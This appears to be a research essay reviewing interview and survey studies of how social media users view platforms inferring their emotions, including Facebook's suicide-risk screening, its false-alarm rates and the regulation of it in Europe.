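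The division looks less clear across the three papers. P5 said she could accept medical or academic research into how people's minds work, provided they knew about it. P3 said at another point that the real issue was why a company was doing this. P7 rejected predictions because she was in control of her own emotions, yet she liked the idea of helpful advertisements while planning a wedding.

People often reject something in general but accept a particular case when someone describes it. The same person might say in one survey that they oppose emotion recognition and in a later one that they would accept it for research. The general objection may still be meaningful, since P5's exception came with a condition about knowledge, and P3 never said that a good purpose would stop it from being invasive.

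Andalibi and Buss argue that emotional data should count as sensitive, just as people already consider their health and financial data sensitive. The interviews support this view reasonably well. If some people object to the inference itself, limits on how a company may use it will not fully satisfy them.

### The harms they expected

Interviewees repeatedly brought up manipulation. P9 worried about companies using emotions to sell things to people who don't understand their own feelings, which she described as "living without thinking". P3 imagined a criminal learning what makes them happy and sending them a tempting email to hack their accounts. P2 assumed marketers manipulate everyone all the time but thought the effect was stronger on social media.

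Participants expected emotion recognition to harm some people more than others. P7 gave the example of advertising expensive products to people who feel especially vulnerable. P10 could not think of a way that emotion recognition would harm them personally, but expected it to harm people with less privilege, perhaps through higher insurance rates.

Others feared that the software would create a false picture of them. P6 said it could turn her into somebody she is not. P5 mentioned systems that look for dangerous people and flag someone for something that may never happen. P10 feared that in the year 2200 the only surviving evidence of how they felt might be a machine's guess about a feeling they never expressed, which they called "emotion of record".

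P6 said that someone who was in a bad place a year ago may have recovered since, and that an advertisement about overcoming heroin addiction could bring it all back. The software's inference might have been right when it was made, but it would be a mistake to keep using it. A long baseline like the one described earlier could make that mistake more likely.

One interviewed user, P3, was concerned about who is responsible when an algorithm gives harmful advice. They said there are laws against a person giving such advice, but someone who follows an algorithm's advice bears all the consequences alone. P3 wasn't against algorithms in general, but wanted companies to treat people's posts as carefully as they would treat a person sitting in front of them.

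Some fears concerned society as a whole. P2 thought that large companies able to understand and manipulate feelings could help a totalitarian government take power or provoke unrest. Andalibi and Buss connect this with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters psychologically. That scandal broke the year before the interviews, which may have made political manipulation easier to imagine.

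### The feed that P2 was afraid of

P2, a 58-year-old woman who used Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn, said she has depression. She had noticed during the past year that Facebook was sometimes bad for her emotional health, and she feared that emotion recognition would make this worse.

She described how a platform might detect from her post that she was depressed, and from her reading that she was drawn to articles that may deepen her depression. It would then classify her as a depressed person who "gobbles up" such material (roughly her words) and show her more of it. Reading it would make her feel worse, which would confirm the classification. She feared this for other people as well as herself, and suspected that platforms were already doing it to some extent.

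Some steps in this sequence are more plausible than others. Depression is hard to detect in a post that only hints at it, but P2 imagined a post that shows it, which is the easiest kind to classify. Ordinary engagement ranking would already detect which articles hold her attention. An estimate of her mood could then bring her more of them or fewer, depending, as with the widower, on what the company wanted its ranking to achieve.

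P2's claim that the articles would make her more depressed is the hardest to judge. The momentary changes in anger and sadness that Piccardi and colleagues detected are very different from depression worsening over months, and none of the feed experiments followed someone like P2 to see whether gloomy articles and depression reinforced each other. Her own experience of Facebook is some evidence, but people also read more gloomy articles because they are already depressed, and it is hard for the person affected to tell which came first.

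P2's fear is therefore reasonable, but it is only partly about emotion recognition, because most of the loop could still run if Facebook never inferred her mood. The inference would add the label "a depressed person", which the platform could use in parts of its service unrelated to the articles she read, and might keep using after she recovered.

### What they said they would do

Many participants said they would change how they used social media if they knew a platform was inferring their emotions. P11 would probably delete his account, or at least post much less, because he would trust the platform less. P5 would give up social media, ask everyone she loves for their phone numbers and text them instead.

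P10 said they would post more vaguely unless something was really important, and that people who know about an algorithm find it hard not to think about it or try to trick it. P8 already watched what she posted and said she would be even more careful. P12, however, did not want to give up Facebook because too many of her friends were there.

Vague posts would protect users by making their emotions harder for software to infer, but friends and family would also learn less about how the writer felt. P10 thought people might end up showing only a persona, so that "no one knows who you actually are". Andalibi and Buss add that leaving is easier for some people than for others. People in marginalised groups may find support online that they cannot get anywhere else, so they would lose the most if they stopped posting.

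### Five sets of folk theories

Grill and Andalibi used the interviews to study folk theories, which are laypeople's informal explanations of how a hidden system works. Even wrong theories matter, because people decide what to post based on what they think the system does. Grill and Andalibi identified 14 folk theories and grouped them into five sets.

| Set | Folk theories | What participants believed |
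|---|---|---|
| Techno-promise theories | Big data; intelligent AI | The software must be accurate because platforms have so much data, or because the technology is so smart |
| Emotion-shaping theories | Techno-deterministic emotion shaping; emotion category reinforcement | People who trust the software may come to feel what it predicts, or learn to fit their feelings into its categories |
| Theories of emotion | Private inner authentic emotions; performative emotions; interactionist emotions; emotional intentions | True feelings are hidden, posts are partly a performance, emotions depend on other people and the situation, and a system should handle them with respect |
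| Technological limitation theories | Inaccurate individual statistics; unrepresentative online data; human-built technology | Statistics miss the individual, posts show only a small part of a life, and the people who build the software misread emotions themselves |
| Meaningful transparency theories | Transparent technology use; transparent intent; transparent technological assemblage | Users should know where and for what a company uses the software, why it wants to, and what data, methods and results are involved |

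The researchers named the theories themselves. Grill built the theories by interpreting themes from the earlier coding, so participants didn't necessarily hold them in such a tidy form. One person could also hold several. P2, for example, expected good predictions because so much data is available about people's shopping and posting, but she also said statistics can never capture everything about an individual.

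Research supports laypeople's doubts about the technology more than their confidence in it. The mistakes Li and colleagues found in language models count against the big data theory, and P2's point about statistics is consistent with the gap between crowds and individuals in Cowen and colleagues' study of faces. P9 thought her pictures might not show her real emotions because people "brand themselves" on social media. Bagdon and colleagues did find differences between the emotions people showed and those they felt, but only in a minority of posts.

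There is less evidence about emotion shaping. P10 feared that people would come to feel whatever a trusted system told them they would feel, and thought this would be worst for young people still learning to understand their emotions. Grill and Andalibi mention earlier research in which some people doubted their own view of their personality when an algorithm disagreed with it. They also mention students who doubted an emotion recognition system unprompted. Neither finding shows that a prediction changed what someone felt. Grill and Andalibi are wary of theories in which technology changes society on its own, but they think the fear deserves attention.

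### Why an accurate reading could feel worse

Some participants said they would be less comfortable with emotion recognition if it were accurate. "If it's not accurate, I'm probably more okay with it," P7 said, but an accurate reading would feel "bizarre". P3 would be more at ease with software that worked poorly, though they would still find it weird. P1 wasn't very worried yet, because they thought emotions were probably hard for computers to recognise. They said an accurate inference about something they had never posted would be especially creepy, since they would have no idea how the platform had made it.

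Correct readings reveal feelings that wrong ones would leave private, and they would be more useful to anybody who wanted to exploit those feelings. People are also more likely to believe a system that is usually right, which would make P10's self-fulfilling prophecy more likely.

In other remarks, interviewees favoured accuracy. P8 said she would probably want the software to get things right. She imagined posting a snarky comment about her child and having the platform take it literally, as if she were a bad parent. P7 found accurate readings bizarre but still wanted accurate advertisements. After a break-up, she wouldn't mind a discount at a yoga studio, but an advertisement for engagement photographers would really upset her. In the interviews about automated help, which raise other questions, some participants also wanted the inferences to be highly accurate.

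P7's two answers are compatible. She was uneasy about software accurately reading her feelings, but she wanted the platform to choose appropriate things to show her. The photographers' advertisement might even have come from an accurate reading, if the platform detected that she was thinking about love but wrongly inferred what she needed.

Better accuracy would remove only some of these concerns. If a platform's software were never wrong, P8 would no longer have to worry about her snarky comment, P6 would no longer have to fear becoming somebody she is not, and nobody would get a false label that lasts until 2200. But P11 still wouldn't have given permission, and P3 would still have no control and nobody to hold responsible. P7's fear about expensive products would get worse, because the company could identify vulnerable people without mistakes. The company would also know exactly when P2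 was depressed and could use that to personalise her feed.

Better accuracy would therefore address the objections about error but not those about consent, control and manipulation, which it would strengthen for some people. The claim that accuracy would remove the concern fails for this group, although the interviews don't show how strongly people would react in practice. No participant had seen a reading of their own emotions, and none had to specify what level of accuracy they had in mind. Seeing a platform's guesses might reassure someone who found them mostly harmless, but not someone who found one uncannily good.

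Grill and Andalibi suggest that designers should treat ambiguity and inaccuracy as desirable because they protect people's privacy and freedom. Ambiguity is a sensible aim if it means letting users keep their feelings unclear. Deliberate inaccuracy is a worse idea, because a platform that acts on inaccurate readings would harm people like P8, and earlier research suggests that the errors would affect some groups more than others. Grill and Andalibi's other advice, that platforms should collect less data and ask permission more often, follows more directly from what participants said.

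### What participants wanted platforms to tell them

None of the participants thought platforms were open enough, and some had not known that emotion recognition existed. They wanted to know when and why a platform was using it. P4 asked which data went into which prediction.

Several interviewees cared most about the results of the analysis. P7 said she would be most comfortable if the company told her what it collected, what it did with the data and what it had found out about her. P1 wanted to know exactly what information a platform had and how it was using it, instead of having to guess from a strangely accurate advertisement. P10 would let companies keep their algorithms secret as long as they made the purpose and the output public. This asks less of companies than publishing their source code, and would probably be more useful to most people.

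Meta's descriptions of its ranking systems give some of this information, but P7 can't learn from a general list of predictions what Facebook has concluded about her.

Participants expected such information to give them a choice. P8 said that if she knew what she was consenting to each time she opened Facebook, she could decide whether it was worth it. She said she might not change anything, but she would at least be making a real decision. P3 would still be uncomfortable, though less so. P5 said a company can say things just to make people feel better, and she wanted proof. She would not understand the technical details herself but thought she could find someone who did.

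Grill and Andalibi noticed that participants mostly imagined acting alone, by posting less, deleting things or leaving. No one suggested organising other users to put pressure on a company. One person leaving Facebook has almost no effect on the company, and that person loses contact with friends. Information would therefore help people like P8 make their own choices but give them little power over what the platform does. Checking the proof P5 demanded would also require access to the system, which friends who understand technology would not have.

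### How much 13 interviews can show

Four of the 13 participants were not entirely uncomfortable. The 13 were not a random sample of American users. Most were women with degrees, and many may have found the survey through the researchers' own networks. Even in a random sample, four out of 13 would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 9% to 61%.

Small samples are much more useful for finding reasons than for counting the people who hold them. If one user in five would give a particular reason, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 13 randomly chosen users will mention it. If only one in twenty would give it, the chance is about even. No new themes appeared in the last three interviews, which suggests that the researchers had found the common reasons among people like those interviewed. This provides little evidence about men who never post about their feelings,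 or about teenagers, whom the study excluded.

Andalibi and Buss reply that they never aimed for a representative sample, and they recommend larger studies of less educated people, children, older adults and people in other parts of the world. They also acknowledge that people worried about privacy may have been more likely to take part, since several participants had already changed their settings or adjusted their posts. This could make the results too negative. But everyone also had to have posted about a painful experience, which could have the opposite effect because it excluded people too worried about privacy to post such things. Grill and Andalibi add that better-off, educated people may underestimate the risks of surveillance, which tends to affect poorer people more. The combined effect of these biases is unknown.

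The order of topics in the interviews may also have influenced participants' answers. They first talked about meaningful, sometimes painful experiences and what emotions meant to them. This made the scenarios concrete, as the researchers intended, but it may also have made emotions seem more precious than they would during ordinary scrolling.

The larger problem is that participants were reacting to a few sentences about an imaginary system. They gave up nothing by saying they would leave, and they hadn't experienced any benefit they might lose. All three papers answer this objection partly by citing a 1998 article by Rhidian Hughes on drug injecting and HIV risk, as evidence that people respond to emotional scenarios much as they do in real life. But Barter and Renold (1999), in *The Use of Vignettes in Qualitative Research*, quote the same article as concluding that "we do not know enough"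 about how answers to such scenarios relate to real life to draw parallels between them. Hughes may have seen similar behaviour in some settings, but the article is weak support for a general rule.

Barter and Renold describe evidence both for and against the idea that people act as they say they would. In one study, carers handled conflict badly both in their answers to scenarios and in their memories of what they had done, although memories are not observed behaviour. In another, most people said that they would leave a violent relationship and seek help, but other research shows that victims often do not. The second example is closer to P5's promise to give up social media, because people who imagine leaving can easily forget the ties that make it hard.

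The researchers' better reply is that they wanted to learn what people value, not to predict what they would do. Barter and Renold agree that scenarios are much safer for studying values. P11's threat to delete his account is good evidence that he would feel violated, but not that he would actually leave Facebook. P2 was still on Facebook even though she suspected that platforms were already using people's emotions to choose what to show them.

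## Screening posts for suicide risk and what users said about automated help

Since 2017 Facebook has used software to look for posts by people who may be thinking about suicide. This is the most persuasive reason any platform has given for inferring what its users feel, and some of the 13 interviewees who disliked emotion recognition made an exception for suicide screening. The software uses much the same signals as a mood-responsive feed would, although suicidal thoughts are different from a low mood.

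### From a post to a call for help

Facebook used to rely on friends and relatives to report worrying posts, but they missed many and reported others too late. Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) explains how engineers trained software to find such posts. In 2021, the company added a note that the article might be out of date, so these details describe the early system.

A simple list of phrases didn't work, because people also write that they want to kill themselves when they have too much homework. The engineers trained a model on posts that friends and family had reported, together with the decisions of Facebook's reviewers. The labels therefore came from observers, as in much emotion recognition, and the model learned to identify posts that a reviewer would consider suicidal.

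Suppose a widower posts, "I can't keep doing this without her." One program splits the text into short sequences of words. Sequences that appear much more often in confirmed suicidal posts than in other posts raise the risk score, and those more common in other posts lower it. A second program scores the comments in the same way. If his sister-in-law replies "Are you OK?", the score rises because someone who knows him has taken the post seriously.

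Facebook later added neural networks that account for the meaning of words. One was trained on comments on posts that reviewers had referred for possible emergency help. Friends were more likely to write things like "Tell me where you are" when the danger was immediate, and "Call anytime" when the case was less urgent.

A random forest, a model made up of many simple decision trees, then combines the text scores with details such as the time of day, the day of the week and the number of reactions. In the best version, text accounted for 80% of the importance and everything else for 20%. If a post scores high enough, it goes to a trained reviewer, who decides whether the widower may need help. If so, he sees options for support the next time he opens Facebook. If the reviewer thinks he is in immediate danger, Facebook can ask the emergency services to make what it calls a wellness check.

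### What Facebook has counted

Facebook's *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (2017) announced the system in March of that year as a limited test in the United States. In November the company extended it to other countries outside Europe. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported over 100 wellness checks in the previous month after the software had found a post. The software also sorted users' reports by urgency, and Facebook told SiliconANGLE (2017) that those marked urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others.

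Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, which Facebook's parent company Meta also owns, reported in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (2020) that the software had found more than 80% of the accounts the company referred to local organisations and emergency services in the United States between August and October 2020. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) reports over 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in 2025, or about 52 a day. That total covers Facebook and Instagram and doesn't separate posts found by software from those that users reported, so it can't be compared directly with the 100 checks in 2017.

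These figures count what the company did. They don't show how many of the people were in danger, accepted help or are alive because of it. Meta says that wellness checks have saved lives, and some probably have, but the benefit of the whole programme is unknown. Measuring it would be hard because withholding emergency calls at random would be unethical. Meta could still follow up the people it refers and publish how often the emergency services found someone at risk. It could also test the milder step in a randomised trial that compares different support messages.

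### Why most alarms can be false

Suicide risk is rare in any large group of users, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 users are at risk, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 users who are at risk and 9,990 who are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
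| Not at risk | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

In a hypothetical example, a detector flags 10,890 people, of whom 900 are at risk, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. Facebook's 2018 article gives no comparable figures for its own system.

A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people. If it caught 60% of people at risk and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else, it would raise 600 true alarms and 999 false ones. About 38% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 400 people at risk instead of 100. Facebook wanted to spare its reviewers false alarms, but it also combined several models to catch as many suicidal posts as possible.

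Human review increases the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the first detector's true alarms and mistakenly confirm 5% of its false ones. They pass on 810 people who are at risk and about 500 who are not, so 62% of the remaining alarms are correct. They also dismiss 90 people who need help. At two minutes a post, the review takes 363 hours.

Human review also reduces privacy, because strangers have read posts by 9,990 people who were not at risk. Roemmich and Andalibi cite a survey about mental health advertising in which people disliked having human reviewers analyse their posts even more than having algorithms do it. Human review may therefore make the system feel more intrusive as well as more accurate.

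Vanessa Callison-Burch, a Facebook product manager, said during the American test that the software was "actually more accurate" than users' reports. Her reason, according to The Independent's *Facebook using artificial intelligence to help suicidal users*, was that people flagged by the software were more likely to be sent support. But reviewers decided who got support, and the model had learned from reviewers' earlier decisions, so the comparison favoured the software and doesn't show which method was better at finding people at risk.

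### Why the European Union got only part of it

In early 2019 Facebook told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that it wanted to bring the full system to Europe. Facebook would have passed some users' details to the police and voluntary organisations. According to the commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), it questioned the legal basis for this and the safeguards for special category data, which includes health information. Facebook relied on a public interest exemption. The commission suggested consulting public health authorities first, and Facebook agreed.

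Tara Hopkins, Instagram's head of policy for Europe, said in GDPR Report's *European privacy laws to blame for continued self harm content says Instagram* (2020) that the law might treat the software as "making a judgement on someone's mental health", although Instagram believed that the public interest justified it. Hopkins described only the legal obstacle, but Helen Dixon, the Irish commissioner, told The Journal in *'Needed further thinking'* (2021) that the project also needed more analysis and that Facebook had accepted this.

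The regulator had no significant concerns about a smaller version that only moderated content. From November 2020, the software could hide posts that probably broke the rules from places such as Explore, Instagram's page of recommendations, and delete them when the confidence level was very high. It could not send them to reviewers who might offer the writer help. Sending someone to the writer's home requires a judgement about the writer and not just the post, which helps explain why the regulator treated it differently from hiding a post.

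Under the compromise, software in the EU could delete a desperate person's post without anyone checking whether that person was safe. Daniel Reidenberg, who directed the American suicide prevention group Save.org, warns on Meta's website that when someone's pain "is shared and then removed, we've missed a chance to save someone's life".

Meta added the missing step in Britain in April 2022, after talks with the country's health department and data protection regulator, but does not appear to have done so in the EU since. Meta's *Suicide prevention*, its current description of the system, says only that the technology helps people "in many countries". Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* quotes Meta's EU risk assessment as saying that legal restrictions prevent Meta from using software to look for such content in Facebook groups.

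### Searches, chatbots and parents

In 2026 Meta began acting on other signs of distress. Ortutay (2026), in *As Meta battles addiction claims in court*, reported in February that Instagram would alert parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searched for suicide or self-harm content within a short time. By late October Meta had extended the alerts to Facebook, according to Bell (2026), in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*.

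In July Meta added alerts for parents about teenagers' conversations with its AI assistant, starting in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. A separate AI system picks out the conversations, and a person checks each one before Meta alerts the parent. If the teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation suggested that an adult or teenager was in imminent danger.

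Missed cases are also a concern. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that assesses technology for children, tested the assistant and found that it regularly missed clear signs of suicide risk. The test examined the chatbot's safety measures, so it doesn't show how well Meta screens posts.

### Why interviewees doubted automated help

In the same 13 interviews, Roemmich and Andalibi asked how participants would feel if a platform used its reading of their emotions to "support your wellbeing or help them feel better", without specifying what form the help would take. Most participants were against it, and they compared software unfavourably with people in four ways.

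Participants felt that automated help lacked care. P1, who had been suicidal, remembered searching Google for ways to die and being shown a hotline number, which "did not strike me as very effective". P5 said that when she posts something private on Tumblr, friends may press the heart button to show they are there, but an algorithm has no such motive. Participants also doubted that software had the expertise to help. P3 said that therapists study for years, and that people who post sad tweets still end up calling a friend.

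Their moral doubts were mostly about companies' financial motives. P2 wasn't convinced that companies would put ethics before their financial interests, and P9 expected the help to end in an attempt to sell her something. P3 was uneasy because an algorithm has no wants and shares no humanity with the person it is helping, so it could do great damage in the wrong hands.

Facebook's system addresses some of these objections, since people review the posts and the support options can lead to a friend or a trained counsellor. It doesn't address the objection from P1, who thought that neither a phone number nor talking to a stranger on a hotline was the best long-term help. One person's experience can't show that hotlines fail, but P1 had been in the situation the system is meant for, while most of the others were imagining it.

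### Help for other people

Some participants were more favourable when they thought about other users. P8 disliked the idea for herself but might accept it, within limits, for young queer people in a crisis. P11, who had objected that nobody had given permission for emotion detection, thought it could be "a very good thing" for people who were an immediate threat to themselves. P6 thought it might help people who had no family to step in.

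Facebook called reports and comments from friends and family its strongest signal, and someone without close friends gets fewer of both. The system therefore probably works least well for isolated people, the group P6 most hoped it would help.

Roemmich and Andalibi suspect that companies' publicity has persuaded people to see surveillance as safety. That may be part of the explanation, but a simpler one is that someone who doesn't expect to become suicidal sees little chance of being among the 900 people the detector finds, and a greater chance of being among the 9,990 false alarms. Such a person can reasonably want the 900 to get help without wanting to be falsely flagged. But the software can't find the 900 without also scanning other people's posts.

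The paper also overstates how uniformly participants rejected automated help. It concludes that they "neither wanted nor needed" it, and that those who hoped it would widen access to support were still uncomfortable with receiving it themselves. Yet P12, one of those hopeful participants, said of information about new treatments, "I would like that", and thought it might help her.

Most participants still expected harm to others. P7 feared that people would believe whatever Facebook told them about their health and overreact. P6, despite her hopes, worried that a misunderstood remark could lead to an investigation. P10 imagined people getting angrier when a machine told them they sounded angry and should call a number. The researchers call this a risk of re-traumatisation, although P10's example sounds closer to irritation. P3 worried that parents would use the technology to monitor their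 children, and Meta began sending parents alerts seven years later.

Some users' acceptance depended on accuracy, context and a good outcome. P7 would find an advertisement for a clinical trial less "slimy" if it were about a rare physical illness rather than her mental health. She also said she couldn't be upset if the help worked and she felt better. P10 wanted some form of certification that the help wouldn't make them feel worse. A platform can improve its accuracy and avoid some contexts, but it can't promise everyone a good outcome. The closest it could come is to publish results for people it has already tried to help.

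### Screening people who haven't agreed to it

Facebook gave users no way to opt out of the screening. Its representative told a journalist that people opt in by using Facebook, according to Roemmich and Andalibi. That is a poor account of consent. A better argument for not asking is that people rarely plan for a suicidal crisis, and someone already in one may not look for a setting to switch on. If only a fifth of the 1,000 people at risk had opted in, the detector in the example would find 180 of them instead of 900. Missing someone can also do more harm than a false alarm, because death is irreversible and an unnecessary message about a helpline takes most people a few seconds to read.

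The argument is much weaker when the next step is a visit from the police. Roemmich and Andalibi warn that American police often respond to people in a mental health crisis with unwarranted violence, and that Black, Brown and Indigenous people suffer most from it. A false alarm exposes someone who was never in crisis to this danger. Roemmich and Andalibi don't report what happened during the checks that Facebook requested, and they call for research with people who have experienced such interventions. Over 19,000 referrals a year should provide plenty of evidence, if Meta and the emergency services collected it.

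Screening may also stop people from talking openly about suicide. In MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), the legal scholar Mason Marks argues that people may keep quiet if they fear a police visit. Friends would then have no chance to respond, and the software would lack the comments it depends on. Nobody knows how often this happens, because posts that people decide not to write leave no record. It is plausible, though, since P10 expected that people would write more vaguely.

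Facebook's safety chief, Antigone Davis, told the same programme that revealing too much about the software could let people "play games with the system". This is a fair reason to keep the exact signals secret, but not to withhold results. Knowing what share of wellness checks found someone in danger would not help anyone evade detection.

P2 thought help would be a good thing if people could refuse it, but that forced help would go too far. A right to opt out would respect much of that view and miss fewer people at risk than requiring people to opt in. If a tenth of those at risk opted out, the detector would still find 810 of them, though the loss would be larger if people at risk were especially likely to leave. On this basis, screening everyone who has not opted out seems defensible if the aim is to offer support, but sending the police needs much better evidence than Meta has published.

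### Using the same inference in a feed

The suicide-screening system shows that a platform can search an enormous number of posts for signs of a mental state and act on what it finds. That makes a mood-responsive feed more feasible, but the benefit of preventing a death does not justify choosing ordinary posts by mood. The feed would act on nearly everyone, many times a day, usually for a much smaller benefit, and people could not review each estimate before it changed the order of someone's posts.

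Sadness is common, so the problem of rare events does not arise in the same form. If 200,000 of the million users were sad, the detector in the example would correctly flag 180,000 of them and wrongly flag 8,000 other users, so 96% of its flags would be right. But no study described so far suggests that software can detect sadness in casual posts that well. A weaker detector that caught 60% of sad users and wrongly flagged 25% of the rest would produce 120,000 correct flags and 200,000 false ones, so most of its flags would be wrong even though sadness is common.

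Meta already uses its suicide-screening software to limit what it recommends. The company allows people to post about their own experience of suicide or self-harm but tries not to recommend those posts. Since 2021 it has also tried not to recommend some posts that depict or trivialise suicide, death or depression. The software classifies the post and doesn't need to estimate any reader's mood.

The case is harder when a reviewer has confirmed that a user is at risk. If that user's feed is full of articles that may deepen depression, as P2 feared hers might be, Facebook would have a serious reason to stop recommending those articles. Much of the argument for suicide screening would apply, because the group would be small and a person would have checked the inference. Facebook would still need evidence that changing the feed helps, and a rule for when the at-risk label expires.

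## How widely the concern is shared

Most of the 13 people in the Michigan interviews disliked the idea of a platform inferring their emotions. Larger studies in Britain and the United States suggest that this discomfort is common when researchers raise the subject. But none of the surveys described here included a question specifically about a feed that responds to users' moods, and how many people say they are worried depends a good deal on the question.

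### Ten focus groups and a fake David Attenborough

*On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) reports on ten online focus groups held in 2021 with 46 British adults from a professional research panel. Three groups were made up of people aged 18 to 34, three of people over 65, two of disabled people and two of people from ethnic minorities.

Emotion recognition is hard to discuss in the abstract, so a moderator took each group through a story. Its main character came across the technology in a smart assistant, a music service, a bus station, a hire car, a child's toy and Facebook, among other places. At most of these points, the group made a choice for the character and then saw a fairly good outcome and a worse one.

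In the Facebook scene, a friend had shared an animation of dancing polar bears, which led to a video of the broadcaster David Attenborough. The groups gave the video a thumbs up or down before discussing that it was a deepfake, a realistic imitation made with AI. Facebook sent the character to its page of climate facts in the good outcome, and in the bad one filled the character's feed with conspiracy theories, including one that COVID-19 vaccines connect people to the 5G phone network.

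Several participants liked the targeted content. Bina found it relevant and "not really intrusive", and Emily was glad to get advertising that suited her. Theo, who knew about emotion profiling from a previous job, said the polar bears would make him laugh, but he also gave one of the strongest objections: "It's a human emotion. We own it."

Participants in all four types of group brought up manipulation, mostly as something that happens to other people. Alice blamed Facebook for persuading her aunt, a nurse, to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine. Joanne knew someone who was "a bag of nerves" and kept forwarding conspiracy videos despite knowing some were fake. A few younger participants included themselves. Carol had caught herself unthinkingly repeating a headline she had read on Facebook.

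These stories are mainly about false information. Alice didn't know whether Facebook had estimated her aunt's emotions, and her aunt could have seen the same posts through ordinary engagement ranking or from a worried friend. The Facebook scene combined emotion profiling with a deepfake and vaccine conspiracies, so the groups had little chance to react to the profiling alone. At least one moderator asked whether adding emotion to Facebook's existing profiling would "make it worse", which invites agreement, although the same moderator also asked about benefits.

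The groups are still useful evidence because their 46 participants expressed much the same fear as the Michigan interviewees, even though they lived in another country, were recruited differently and included 13 people over 65.

### Two ways to manipulate someone

From these discussions, Bakir and colleagues distinguish two kinds of manipulation. One is the covert use of a person's weaknesses, for example if a company sold the widower sessions with a psychic on the nights when its software rated him saddest. The groups feared this both on social media and with the toy, which would report a child's feelings to the parents. Ron suspected that the toy was really meant to find problems so that its maker could sell the parents solutions.

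The other is damage to people's ability to think and act rationally, which came up only in the discussion of social media. The clearest example is Joanne's acquaintance, who shared videos they knew were false. The concern here is the effect of months of such material on someone's judgement, rather than a single sale made when they feel low.

The distinction helps because the remedies differ. A ban on using estimates of sadness to choose advertisements could protect the widower's money, but it would not help Joanne's acquaintance if ordinary engagement ranking was supplying the videos. The second kind is also much harder to prove. People often describe relatives who disagree with them as irrational, and the aunt may still have been able to weigh the evidence but done it badly.

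Bakir and colleagues accept that the real effects are unclear. They cite experiments run with Meta during the 2020 American election, in which changes to people's feeds greatly altered what they saw but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes over three months. The focus groups show that people fear manipulation but do not establish how often it works.

### What 2,068 British adults were asked

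The same researchers then wrote questions for an online survey of 2,068 adults, demographically representative of the UK, which the polling company ICM Unlimited ran from 29 June to 1 July 2022. Respondents first read that some technologies try to measure emotions, for instance by analysing social media posts, faces or voices. They then answered questions about ten uses of these technologies, and for most of these uses, a majority were uncomfortable.

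Two of the ten uses dealt with manipulation. The figures below are percentages. For the statements about concerns, "uncomfortable" means the person shared the concern.

| Statement, shortened | Comfortable | Don't know | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and bots: I would be comfortable with their use for political and social causes | 19 | 22 | 59 |
| Deepfakes and bots: I would be concerned about telling what is real | 9 | 19 | 72 |
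| Deepfakes and bots: I would be concerned about telling what is really popular | 7 | 21 | 73 |
| Toy: I would be comfortable, as it sounds like fun | 38 | 28 | 34 |
| Toy: I would be concerned about what it says or advises | 13 | 24 | 63 |
| Toy: I would be concerned about where the emotional data goes | 9 | 22 | 68 |

The paper's abstract reports that large majorities worry about being manipulated through social media. That is a fair summary of the 72% and 73%, but the question described deepfakes that deliver "emotionally powerful but false messages" and bots, which are automated accounts that pose as people and make a message look popular. It did not describe a platform that reads users' moods. Deepfakes and bots can stir up emotions without estimating anyone's, so someone could be appalled by them and still be happy for Facebook to detect that they are sad.

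The toy is closer to a mood-responsive feed, although it is for children. It would interpret emotion in a child's voice and try to cheer up a sad child, much as a feed might try to cheer up the widower. People were almost evenly split on whether this sounded like fun, but twice as many worried about where the data would go as rejected the toy itself.

An earlier British survey by Andrew McStay, one of the researchers, reportedly found that 50.6% of respondents were uncomfortable with emotion detection, 30.6% were comfortable if the data was anonymous, 8.2% were comfortable even if it was linked to them, and 10.4% were unsure. It is unclear what setting the question described, but it may have been advertising, the subject of McStay's 2016 article on public attitudes. The survey doesn't establish whether people feel the same about feeds. If they do, only the 8.2% would be comfortable, because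 a feed has to link its estimate of a person's emotions to their account in order to reorder their posts.

### Americans on emotion recognition in social media

Nazanin Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber included social media among the 11 settings in their survey of nearly 600 people, *Public Perceptions About Emotion AI Use Across Contexts in the United States*. The others were public spaces, health care, the workplace, job interviews, consumer research, border control, children's toys, education, cars and personal pursuits.

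The University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025) reports low comfort with emotion recognition in all 11 settings, including health care, where comfort was highest. People were especially uneasy about its use in social media, job interviews and consumer research. This is the most direct evidence that dislike of emotion recognition on social media extends well beyond the 13 interviewees.

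The university's article gives no scores, so it doesn't show whether people were mildly uneasy or firmly opposed. "Social media" also covers many uses, and different respondents may have imagined a suicide check, an advertisement or a gentler feed. People were somewhat more comfortable with software detecting happiness and surprise, but a mood-responsive feed would mostly try to detect sadness, anger and loneliness.

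*Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression* reports a survey about software that looks for signs of depression in Facebook posts in order to target advertisements, including ones for mental health care. Respondents were uncomfortable with the analysis, and least comfortable with advertising by brands and businesses. They agreed that the analysis could widen access to services and reach people who struggle to ask for help, but also that it could expose people, stigmatise them and intrude on their privacy. On balance, they did not think the benefits outweighed the risk to privacy.

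These respondents were uncomfortable with the technology even though they could see its advantages. This counts against the assumption, which companies often make, that people object to a technology only because nobody has explained its advantages. However, the result concerns depression, which is a medical condition, and people may mind less if a platform detects that they are bored or had a bad day at work.

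### Is it the emotion or the tracking?

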